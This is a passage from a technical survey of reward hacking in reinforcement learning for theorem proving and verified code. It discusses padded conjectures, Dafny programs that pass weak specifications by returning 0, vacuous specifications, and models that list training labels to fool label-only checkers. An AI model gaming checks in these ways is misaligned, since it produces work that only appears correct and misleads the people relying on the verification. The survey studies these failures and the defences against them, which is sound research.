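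### Theorems that are hard for no good reason

A conjecturer rewarded more for harder theorems can make them needlessly complicated, which is the opposite failure from that of the translator that wrote `False`. Dong and Ma tried to prevent this with a filter that divides the length of a conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture itself. The filter discards the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios, which are long statements with short proofs.

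Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of a different remedy in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They started with 3,323 Lean problems and had a conjecturer write a simpler, related problem for each one the prover had not solved. The conjecturer's reward was the product of two scores. The first was one minus the prover's success rate on the new problem, or zero if the prover never succeeded or the problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. The second came from a guide, a copy of the starting model with a little extra training, which judged whether the new problem was relevant and cleanly stated.

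Without the guide's score, the conjecturer began writing long theorems whose conclusions joined many claims with "or". The share of its theorems with such conclusions rose to nearly 100%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to almost ten times the original length. With the guide, both measures stayed close to their values in the original problems.

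Joining statements with "or" makes a theorem weaker but more complicated. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, but the prover must work out which one, so its success rate can be low even though the theorem is weak. A reward for difficulty cannot separate this kind of difficulty from the kind that teaches a prover something.

Without the guide, the conjecturer gave the prover many more solvable problems, but the prover did slightly worse on the original ones. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share solved over time and estimated that it would level off at 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point gap is only a little above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution, but the guided version was also ahead throughout training. Even without the guide, the system clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, so practice still helped despite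 the effort wasted on complicated theorems.

With guidance, the conjecturer also usefully simplified an unsolved triangle problem by adding an assumption about the order of the side lengths. A prover that added such an assumption to a theorem it had to prove would be cheating, unless it also covered the other orders. The simplified problem is good practice, though, because proving the original requires splitting it into such cases, and the final score depends only on the original.

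The guide is a language model that assigns rewards, so a conjecturer could learn to exploit it. Bailey and colleagues looked for flawed problems in a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to score such problems lower. They expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the prover improves.

### Measuring the variety of theorems

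In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems only if every prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both. A simple conjecturer moves from a theorem to a random neighbour. They prove that if the network is well enough connected and training generalises as they assume, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds of self-play.

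That number can be misleading, because the theorems counted could just be ever more complicated arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within τ steps of one the prover can already prove, where τ is a small number chosen in advance. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. If the first prover's six are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has more theorems within τ steps and so counts as more diverse.

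To turn this into a training goal, they measure the spread of the conjecturer's theorems. Start from a theorem drawn at random from the conjecturer's output, take τ random steps through the network, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. The diversity is

1 / Σ q(x)² / π(x)

where the sum runs over all theorems and π(x) is a weight that depends on the random walk. If every theorem has the same number of neighbours, all the weights can be 1. Ending at any of ten theorems with equal probability then gives a diversity of 10. If one of the ten has probability one half and the other nine share the rest equally, the diversity falls to 3.6.

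Chen and Li prove that, under their assumptions about training, high diversity guarantees that many theorems are within reach. Their improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximise this diversity. This requires an estimate of how much the neighbours' surroundings overlap, which a trained model can provide by representing each theorem as a list of numbers.

Unlike STP's reweighting, this measure doesn't need a collection of human problems to imitate. But it counts theorems whether or not they are interesting, and there are far more long, padded theorems than short ones. If padded theorems have many padded neighbours, a conjecturer could score well by spreading its conjectures across them.

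## Programs proved correct against specifications that ask too little

Comparing the submitted statement with the original stops a model from editing what it has to prove, but doesn't help if the original was too weak. Max Tan ran into this problem in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, while training a model to write Dafny programs for specifications it could not change.

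The tasks came from a benchmark that Tan had helped to build, described in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding is the paper's term for generating verified programs from formal specifications. For the first training run, Tan used tasks that language models had translated into Dafny from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems. Each prompt contained the problem in English, its formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in.

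Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 of these tasks and held back 265 for testing. For each training task, the model wrote eight programs. A program scored 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did not compile. It also scored 0 if the model had changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or used a command such as `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. Over 430 training steps, the average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

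### Returning zero and calling the answer

Tan then read some of the programs. One task, about packing cowbells, had this specification, shown here with the inputs left out and the model's solution filled in:

```
method solve(...) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The English problem requires a particular number, but the specification requires only one that isn't negative. Dafny correctly accepts the program, even though it is useless for packing cowbells.

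In another task, the specification contained a function that computes the answer. With the input conditions left out, the task and the model's solution were:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Tan calls both programs specification hacking, but only the cowbell program is a false positive. The farm program returns the right area for every valid input. It is a weak training example, though, because the model can pass by copying a function's name from the prompt. It is hard to see how a better specification would avoid this, since the whole problem is one formula.

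Both weaknesses were already in the specifications, and Tan's model could only take advantage of them. This sets it apart from the provers that altered their theorems and from the model in *Re:Form* (2025), which wrote its own specifications and learned to make them weak.

GRPO training can still favour trivial programs on such tasks because they pass more reliably. A program that packs the cowbells probably needs a loop, and Dafny must prove that the loop terminates and never reads outside the list, while a program that just returns 0 requires almost no proof.

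Tan's formal measure of hacking would have missed both examples. It counts an accepted program as a hack only if the program changed the specification or switched off part of the verification, and neither program did. Programs caught doing either of these things already received no reward, so the measured hack rate would have been close to zero however weak the specifications were.

There is little evidence of how often this happened. Tan examined only the five held-out problems whose outputs were logged at each checkpoint, and describes the analysis as diagnostic rather than exhaustive. The programs for these five became short early in training and then changed little, which is consistent with either shortcuts or correct solutions to easy problems.

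This doesn't show how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications. Dafny can compile programs to Python, so Tan could have run the verified programs on the test cases that come with the APPS problems and counted how many solved the original problem, but the thesis reports no such test.

### Credit for code that compiles

The 0.1 reward for compiling gave the model something to learn from when almost none of its programs verified. It also gave trivial programs some reward on nearly every task. For example, `result := 0` compiles on any task that returns an integer, so it earns 1 if the specification is weak enough for it to verify and 0.1 otherwise.

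Suppose a serious attempt at a well-specified task compiles with probability b and verifies with probability p. Its average reward is p + 0.1(b − p), which exceeds the 0.1 earned by returning 0 only if p is greater than (1 − b)/9. If half of the serious attempts compile, more than 5.6% of all serious attempts must verify to average more than 0.1.

GRPO adds to the problem, as it did for partly faithful translations, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. On hard tasks, most groups contain no program that verifies, and in those groups a program that compiles earns as large an advantage as one that verifies would.

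Tan reports that the model moved toward simple templates that compile even when they don't verify. But credit for compiling cannot explain most of the first run's reward. At least 53.4% of the programs must have verified for the average reward to reach 0.581, even if all the others compiled.

Partial credit can work well if it goes to the right parts of a proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a program credit for the share of its specification's proof obligations that Dafny could prove. These obligations are the separate facts that make up a proof of correctness, such as that an array access stays in bounds or that a postcondition holds. When every type of obligation had equal weight, a program that compiled but whose postcondition was left unproved scored about as well as one whose postcondition was proved for a simple case.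 The researchers therefore gave postconditions four times the weight of loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

With those weights and a large bonus for complete proofs, a 35-billion-parameter model went from verifying 66.1% of held-out DafnyBench programs to verifying 93.5%. With an all-or-nothing reward under the same settings, it reached 71.0%. Partial credit for proving part of the specification evidently helped, whereas Tan's partial credit required no proof.

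### Filtering out the weak tasks

To remove the bad tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the English problem, and for leakage, meaning how much of the solution it gave away. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. Tan presumably also required a leakage score of at most 1, but the formula in the thesis repeats the faithfulness condition where the leakage condition should be.

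Only 29% of the APPS tasks were kept, the lowest share of any source, compared with 58% of tasks from other sources. Some of the discarded tasks may just have been too easy, but the first run seems to have used the worst part of the benchmark. It may even have used tasks that the benchmark's makers, Bursuc and colleagues, had rejected. Tan's 618 training and 265 test tasks total 883, exactly the number of APPS tasks they had in Dafny before their compilation, formatting and quality checks reduced it to 677.

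On the filtered tasks, a 7B model's held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Its reward on training tasks also fell over those last 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting is not a good explanation. Both final figures are just below 0.1, the reward a model would earn if all its programs compiled and none verified. The model may have ended up earning its reward mostly for compiling, but this is speculative because the thesis doesn't report separate figures for compiled and verified programs.

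The lower rewards don't show how much hacking the filter removed, because the second run also used seven more sources, left out the easiest tasks and required answers in a new format. Testing the first run's model on the filtered APPS tasks it had not trained on would have been more direct, but the thesis has no score for that model on the filtered set.

Tan next trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the filtered tasks and let it make up to four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model received its program and Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The penalty for changing the specification was now 0.5.

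According to the thesis's abstract, this multi-turn training raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the tables support only the 31.1%. The 9.7% is the final reward from Tan's single-turn training of a smaller model, not a pass rate. The larger model used in the multi-turn training started at 5.4%.

| Run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, APPS tasks | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
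| | Share verified, implied by the reward | 0–2.2% | 53.4–58.1% | 48.8–53.9% |
| 7B, filtered tasks | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| | Share verified, implied by the reward | 0–0.3% | 16.3–24.7% | 0–9.7% |
| 30B, filtered tasks | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The implied ranges follow from the reward rule. The top of each range is the value if no unverified program compiled, and the bottom is the value if as many compiled as possible. From the corrected starting point, the multi-turn run improved by about 26 percentage points, rather than the 21 implied by the abstract. A comparison with the 7B model provides little evidence about the value of extra attempts, because Tan changed the model, the reward and the training method at the same time.

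Much of the larger model's improvement was in submitting a program at all. Badly formatted answers fell from about 70% of held-out attempts to 1–2%, and programs that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%. Programs that verified rose from 1–2% of attempts to about 10%.

Dafny's error messages rarely helped the model. Of 90 logged held-out episodes that ended in success, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In 52.5% of logged training episodes that began with a failure, the model later submitted empty or nearly empty code. In one, it replaced a serious loop with `{}`, which compiled and so qualified for the same 0.1 reward as the loop. Tan doesn't report how often the model submitted such code before training, so the reward may not be the cause.

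### What blocking edits leaves unsolved

The simplest way to trivialise a Dafny task is to replace its postcondition with `ensures true`. Bursuc and colleagues guard against this at two stages. When one language model translates a specification from another language, a second model checks the translation against the source for lost conditions, such as a postcondition replaced with `true`. When a model later solves the task, it supplies only the missing code, and a script inserts that code into the original file, so the model cannot rewrite the postcondition.

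The script also looks for commands that switch off the proof checker. Bursuc and colleagues had worried that a model might try a subtler trick, opening a comment in one piece of code and closing it in a later one so that Dafny ignores the specification in between, but no model did.

Models edit specifications when they can. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, untrained models altered the specification in 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on model size, despite instructions not to. The reward ranked a verified program with an altered specification below an honest partial proof, and the rate of alteration fell to nearly zero in the 35-billion-parameter model's Dafny runs. But the same reward would have given full marks to a program that returned 0 for the cowbell problem, because that specification had not been altered.

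Bursuc and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. One Lean task was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates. Besides requiring the result to be sorted, its specification said that for every x:

```
x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1
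```

A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input and proved it correct. Under the specification, x must be in the output if and only if x is in the original list and appears exactly once in the output. When the output is empty, both sides are false for every x, so the condition holds. Any sorted selection of distinct elements from the original list would also pass. The mistake is the count condition after the "and", which depends on the program's own output, so leaving an element out removes the requirement to include it.

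Bursuc and colleagues had not trained this model on the task, so a model can produce such answers without a training run like Tan's. They also gave models no English description or unit tests, so it is hard to fault the model for solving the problem it was given. Tan's model had the English description and still returned 0, but its reward depended only on the formal specification.

That Lean task came from CLEVER, a benchmark of hand-curated problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, flagged 80 of the benchmark's reference entries. CLEVER's authors accepted every finding, so careful human work evidently does not guarantee a sound specification.

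To guard against leaked answers, Bursuc and colleagues partly rely on ghost functions, which a Dafny specification can mention but a running program cannot call. If `RemainingFarmArea` were a ghost function, the model's one-line solution would no longer compile. But the model could still copy the formula from the function's body, so the leak would be only slightly harder to exploit.

### Testing the specification

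A specification is weak if some wrong program satisfies it, so a natural test is to look for such a program before training. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems, combines human review with negative test cases, which check that a specification rejects wrong outputs. For the cowbell problem, any non-negative wrong answer would have shown that the postcondition was too weak.

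*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter tests to specifications for 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The original buggy code must fail to verify, and so must most versions of the corrected code with one small change. Language models then try to write an incorrect program that verifies, and to reconstruct the fix from the specification alone. If either attempt succeeds, the specification is revised or the task is dropped. The tests require a correct solution to start from, and a failed attempt may only mean that the model was not capable enough.

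Tan could have caught the cowbell specification with a much cruder test: running Dafny on `result := 0` for every integer-valued task. This would have taken at most 883 verifier calls, compared with about 200,000 in the first training run. It would have missed the sorting specification, which takes an empty list to exploit, and any weakness that a constant can't exploit.

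## Models that write their own specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, constant programs could pass verification because someone else had written specifications that were too weak. A model that writes its own specifications can also make them too weak. In the usual task, the model is given a finished program without its `requires` and `ensures` clauses. It must add them, along with hints such as loop invariants that help Dafny complete the proof, without changing the code.

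Verification cannot rank the specifications a model might write for a program. Dafny accepts `ensures true`, which every result satisfies, as well as an exact description of what the program does. But a weak specification limits what Dafny can prove about the rest of the code, because when it checks a method's callers it uses the method's specification and ignores the body. Suppose a method returns the largest element of an array, but its specification guarantees only a number at least as large as every element. Dafny then can't prove anything about a caller that depends on the result being in the array, even though it always is.

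### Too weak and too strong

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, describe the problem with two sets of input-output pairs. Write ⟦P⟧ for the pairs that the program can produce and ⟦S⟧ for the pairs that the specification permits. Two inclusions are then possible:

- ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧: the specification permits everything the program does.
- ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧: the program does everything the specification permits.

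Dafny proves only that a specification permits every input-output pair the program produces. A specification that rules out any of those pairs is too strong for the program, and one that permits other pairs is too weak. If it permits those pairs and no others, it describes the program exactly. A pair whose input violates the precondition counts as permitted, so a precondition that excludes too many inputs also makes a specification too weak.

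"Too weak" and "too strong" are clearer terms here than "sound" and "complete", which two papers use in nearly opposite ways. *SpecRL* calls a specification sound if the first inclusion holds and complete if the second does. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of verified programming tasks in Lean, compares a specification with a reference specification and calls it sound if it is strong enough to rule out whatever the reference rules out. `ensures true` is therefore sound but incomplete in *SpecRL*'s usage, and complete but unsound in *VERINA*'s.

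### Testing specifications with impossible outputs

SpecRL adds a reward for strength. Its running example is a method that returns the largest element m of an array a of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. Here is a weak specification:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

A stronger one drops the precondition and requires the result to be in the array:

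```
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

Both verify. To tell them apart, SpecRL tries them on outputs that the method could never produce:

| Input | Real output | Impossible output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Permits | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Permits | Rejects |
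| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Permits | Permits |

The weak specification rejects one of the four pairs and scores 0.25, while the stronger one rejects three and scores 0.75. Adding `ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` to the stronger one would make it reject the remaining pair, which has an empty array, and raise its score to 1.

To make these pairs, a language model first proposes inputs, including boundary cases. The pipeline runs the method on them to get the real outputs, and the language model then suggests plausible wrong ones. All the methods are deterministic, so each input has only one possible output. Another language model looks for weaknesses that the tests might miss, and the pipeline adds tests for those. Huang and colleagues built 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs this way for about $250.

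The reward has four stages. An answer earns 0.05 if it contains a readable Dafny file, another 0.15 if the file compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to the share of impossible pairs it rejects. The weak specification above therefore earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875.

Huang and colleagues give no reward to answers with vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without this rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. They were concerned that the model would settle on vacuous clauses and need many updates to rediscover useful ones. Answers that change the program or use `assume` also earn nothing.

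This rule probably stops only the most obvious cases. The clause `ensures m >= -1` is not vacuous, but it rejects none of the four pairs and would still earn 0.50. Even a serious specification that always compiled and rejected every impossible pair would have to verify more than 37.5% of the time to average more than 0.50.

### What the extra reward achieved

Huang and colleagues trained four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that had already had supervised fine-tuning on example specifications. They tested the models on 232 longer programs from outside the training set. According to the abstract, the 7B model, given eight attempts per program, improved on supervised fine-tuning by 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness, their name for the share of impossible pairs rejected. These are relative gains. Verification rose from 11.21% to 16.81% of programs, which is 13 more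 programs, and completeness rose from 21.35% to 27.00%.

The completeness scores must include specifications from programs that did not verify. On single attempts, only 10.40% of the 7B model's answers verified, but completeness was 24.30%. If unverified answers had counted as zero, completeness could not have exceeded 10.40%. Some of the specifications that contributed to the 24.30% may therefore describe their programs incorrectly. Scoring only verified answers would better test whether the model had learned to write useful specifications.

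Completeness can be misleading by itself. In an ablation on the 1.5B model, Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verifying. Completeness on single attempts rose to 29.42%, compared with 22.24% for the full method, but the model verified fewer programs than before reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, `ensures false` rejects every impossible pair, but only because it rejects all pairs.

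Without the reward for rejecting impossible pairs, completeness was 19.11%, lower than with the full reward but higher than the 17.80% before reinforcement learning. By this measure, training on verification did not weaken the specifications. The ban on vacuous clauses presumably stayed in place, which may be why completeness did not collapse.

Rejecting every impossible pair would not guarantee a useful specification either, because a model could pass by rewriting the program's algorithm as a postcondition. Such a specification is exact but gives a reader no independent description to compare with the code. *AuXSpec* (2026) uses a judge to detect this. It gives full reward to specifications that state a condition on the answer and only 0.4 to those that build a list of candidates and state the condition over that list. The judge has a separate category, tautological, for specifications that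 compute the answer. Ye and colleagues found no copied code in specifications written by models that had the program in their prompt, but those models had not been trained with a reward for exactness.

### Rewarding specifications at least as strong as a reference

*Re:Form* (July 2025) tests training on verification alone more directly. The researchers first rewarded models for specifications that compiled and verified. The models left out clauses Dafny could not prove and wrote trivial ones, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"` and a condition that ended in `|| true`.

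They then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If R is the reference and G the generated specification, Dafny has to prove two implications:

- R's precondition ⇒ G's precondition
- R's precondition ⇒ (G's postcondition ⇒ R's postcondition)

The first ensures that G covers every input R covers, and the second ensures that, on those inputs, G rules out every output R rules out. A model can earn this reward with a specification better than the reference, so it does not have to imitate the reference's wording.

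The results on 512 held-out programs were as follows. The last column divides the second percentage by the first.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as reference | Strong share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% | 55% |
| 3B | Verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% | 36% |
| 3B | Verification and strength rewards | 75.0% | 44.7% | 60% |
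| 14B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| 14B | Verification and strength rewards | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

Under the verification reward, the share of the 14B model's programs that passed verification rose by almost 30 percentage points, but the share with a specification at least as strong as the reference rose by only 3 points. Most of the additional accepted specifications were therefore weaker than the reference, or Dafny could not prove that they were at least as strong. Training the same starting model with the strength reward raised the second share by 21 points. This is good evidence that the verification reward caused drift, in the sense that useful answers increased much less than they would have under a better reward.

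The evidence for a decline is less clear. The researchers write that the share of strong specifications kept falling during training on verification alone, but the figures in their table are all above the starting level. The share may have risen early and then fallen, and the table may show a point before the end of training. The comparison also somewhat favours the strength reward, because it uses the same test that the second group of models trained on.

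In one example, a method finds a princess in a grid and returns her position. The reference specification assumes that there is a princess and requires the returned square to contain her. After training on verification alone, the model wrote a specification that guaranteed only that each coordinate lay between −1 and the edge of the grid. The model trained with the strength reward wrote one that also covered grids without a princess, for which the method returns (−1, −1). The researchers call this specification strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, it is weaker in one respect, because it allows outputs such as (−1, 3), which the reference rules out.

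Rewarding verification may also discourage models from trying unusual specifications. For about 8% of programs, the main 3B model wrote a meaningful postcondition that went beyond everything in 128 samples from the model before reinforcement learning. A version rewarded for compiling and strength, but not for verification, did so for over 17% of programs. It verified somewhat fewer programs but did about as well on strength.

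Weak specifications remained common even with the strength reward. The researchers examined 115 failures of the 3B model and classified 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. Some of the 60 may not have been weak, because this group includes cases where the comparison failed to parse.

### When the reference is a poor standard

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the reference specifications in *Re:Form*, and Dafny could accept weak ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a method searches a list for a name and returns whether it found a match. The reference requires a match to exist if the method returns true, but it lets the method return false on every list. It rejects only two of eight impossible pairs.

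A model trained with the *Re:Form* reward added that the method must return true if the first item matches. This raised the score to only five out of eight, but it earned the full reward because the specification was now stronger than the reference. The SpecRL model required the method to return true exactly when some item matches, which rejects all eight. A graded score can keep rewarding improvements after a comparison with the reference already gives full reward.

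A reference also fixes one reading of an ambiguous task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, the audit of the CLEVER benchmark, the system judged 157 of 161 specifications from one run of Claude Opus 4.6 to be valid readings of the task. Only 56 were provably equivalent to CLEVER's references, mainly because many references contained errors or took a different reading. CLEVER's equivalence requirement is stricter than *Re:Form*'s requirement, but a reward based on either could penalise a good specification. A reward for equivalence can also favour a bad one, since any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

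### Verified programs with no postcondition

Models can leave specifications almost empty even when training never rewarded them for it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) distinguish three "failure surfaces" where a verified program can fall short. Surface A is whether the verifier accepts the program. Surface B is whether its specification refers to the intended conditions, which they test by looking for an `ensures` clause that names a predicate or function from a separate specification file. Surface C is whether the specification means what the user wanted.

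One study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% passed the Surface B check. On two other problem sets, 2.7% and 2.3% passed.

The prompt is a plausible cause, though Vempaty and colleagues did not test another prompt. Its worked example contains a method with no postcondition. It also contains a list of `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model mostly followed this pattern. Its programs were usually good, since 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance showed only that they met more basic conditions, such as terminating, and not that they computed the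 right answer.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a specification can fail their Surface B check without being vacuous. The exact postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` fails because it names no predicate from the separate file, while a clause that names a predicate defined as `true` passes. The 94.7% without any postcondition is therefore more informative than the gap between 99.1% and 1.9%, which partly reflects where the model put its conditions.

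The paper's own system, VCG, accepts only components that pass the check. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on problems from VeriContest. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed, only 535 also met the benchmark's full standard, which tests the precondition and postcondition separately. Most of the programs that passed the hidden tests therefore probably had a faulty specification.

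### Lost edge cases

The examples in *VERINA* show subtler faults than a missing postcondition. The benchmark has 189 tasks, each with an English description and a human-checked reference specification. In several cases, OpenAI's o4-mini described the main behaviour correctly but missed an edge case.

In one task, a program must return the smallest single-digit prime that divides a number n. The reference postcondition requires the answer 0 if there is no such prime or if n is 0. The model's postcondition allowed 0 only if none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divided n. All four divide 0, so when n was 0, the model's postcondition permitted 2 and rejected the correct answer, 0, which meant that no correct program could satisfy it.

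Another task adds two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. The model's specification required the sum to be right and every digit to be below 10 but did not forbid leading zeros, so both [2, 1] and [2, 1, 0] would count as 12. In a third task, the program must find the k most frequent elements of a list. The model's precondition required k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements, although the two can also be equal. This excluded the list [5] with k = 1, so a program could return anything for that input.

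Preconditions written by o4-mini more often allowed too many inputs than too few. Of these preconditions, 10.7% allowed inputs that the reference excluded, and 0.6% excluded inputs that the reference allowed. One task description specified two lists, each with no repeated numbers, the second containing every number in the first. The model wrote `True` as the precondition, so a program would have had to meet the postcondition even on lists that broke these rules. This makes the specification too strong and the proof harder. Rewarding verification would discourage this mistake but might encourage models to exclude awkward inputs.

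### Exact descriptions of the wrong program

Finding these mistakes requires a description of what the user wanted. SpecRL's tests come from running the program, so any bug in the program counts as correct behaviour. If a program for the prime-factor task returned 2 when n was 0, SpecRL would treat 2 as the real output and could include 0, the right answer, among the impossible outputs. A specification would then have to reject 0 to get full marks.

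*Re:Form* gives a small example of a specification that goes beyond the code. The researchers gave their trained model a faulty method named `Abs`, which returned its input x unchanged even when x was negative. The model wrote that the output y must be at least 0 and equal to either x or −x. Dafny could not prove that the code met this specification, which exposed the bug. Under SpecRL's reward, this answer would earn 0.20 for compiling, while `ensures y == x`, an exact description of the faulty code, would earn 1.

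## Rules and programs graded on a finite set of examples

A test suite, unlike a formal specification, covers only some of the permitted inputs. A checker for logical rules has the same limit if it tests only whether a rule labels each listed case correctly. Either will accept an answer that works only on the examples.

### Listing the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. Here is a tiny puzzle:

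```
eastbound(train0).   has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).
westbound(train1).   has_car(train1, car1).   car_color(car1, blue).
```

One correct rule is that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red, where `:-` means "if":

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

A model can also get every label right by repeating the labels:

```
eastbound(train0).
westbound(train1).
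```

A checker that only compares labels accepts both answers. Helff and colleagues call this check extensional verification. They also use isomorphic verification, which runs each answer on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names. For example, `train0` becomes `t1` and `car0` becomes `c1`, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still works because it names no particular train, but the list fails because the copy contains no `train0`. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

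Some shortcuts look like rules. GPT-5 wrote one that classifies a train as eastbound if it has `car0_1` or any of several other named cars, which effectively lists the eastbound trains. Renaming exposes this shortcut too, but it would not expose a list that identified each train by its properties, such as "has a short red car and a long blue one, or has three green cars", because renaming does not change those properties. Detecting that kind of list would require testing it on trains the model had not seen.

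### Which models took the shortcut

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, and each model answered each puzzle once. The table gives results for some of the models. "Solved" means the answer passed the isomorphic check.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Tokens used | Hardest 250 solved | Shortcuts in hardest 250 | Shortcuts in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 9.4M | 50% | 1 | 4 |
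| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 13.1M | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 4.9M | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 1.2M | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 6.2M | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 14.6M | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 16.0M | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 2.7M | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | Presumed not | 2.7M | 14% | 0 | 0 |
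| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 0.3M | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Shortcuts can inflate a score. A checker that only compared labels would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77% of the hardest puzzles, when it had solved 3%.

Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles, with 459 of the 500 in the two harder tiers. GPT-5 nano produced most of the shortcuts, but the pattern holds without it, since 128 of the remaining 132 were in the harder half.

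More reasoning also brought more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort and 83 at high effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go partly into finding ways around the checker. But over the same range, the model's success rate on the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 44%, so most of the additional accepted answers were real rules. Some shortcuts may also occur because a model that finds no rule after a long search still has to answer, and a list at least fits the data.

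Helff and colleagues emphasise that every shortcut came from a model trained with RLVR. This is weak evidence that RLVR was the cause. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so it is an assumption that they were trained with RLVR. The models without RLVR also mostly wrote far less, and GPT-5 mini's count rose from 0 to 83 with a change in reasoning effort alone. GPT-4o may therefore have taken no shortcuts because its answers were short. The Ministral models wrote more, but only 47% to 61% of their answers were valid in the logical language. OLMo-3 32B was trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts.

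OLMo-3.1 is a more useful comparison because it had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but more RLVR. It took shortcuts 13 times in 1,000, which is still rare. It also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles (81% against 99%), so the two models differ in more than how often they answer with lists.

### The same model with two verifiers

Helff and colleagues then tested the effect of the verifier directly, which the comparison between models cannot do. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one copy's reward came from the extensional verifier and the other's from the isomorphic verifier.

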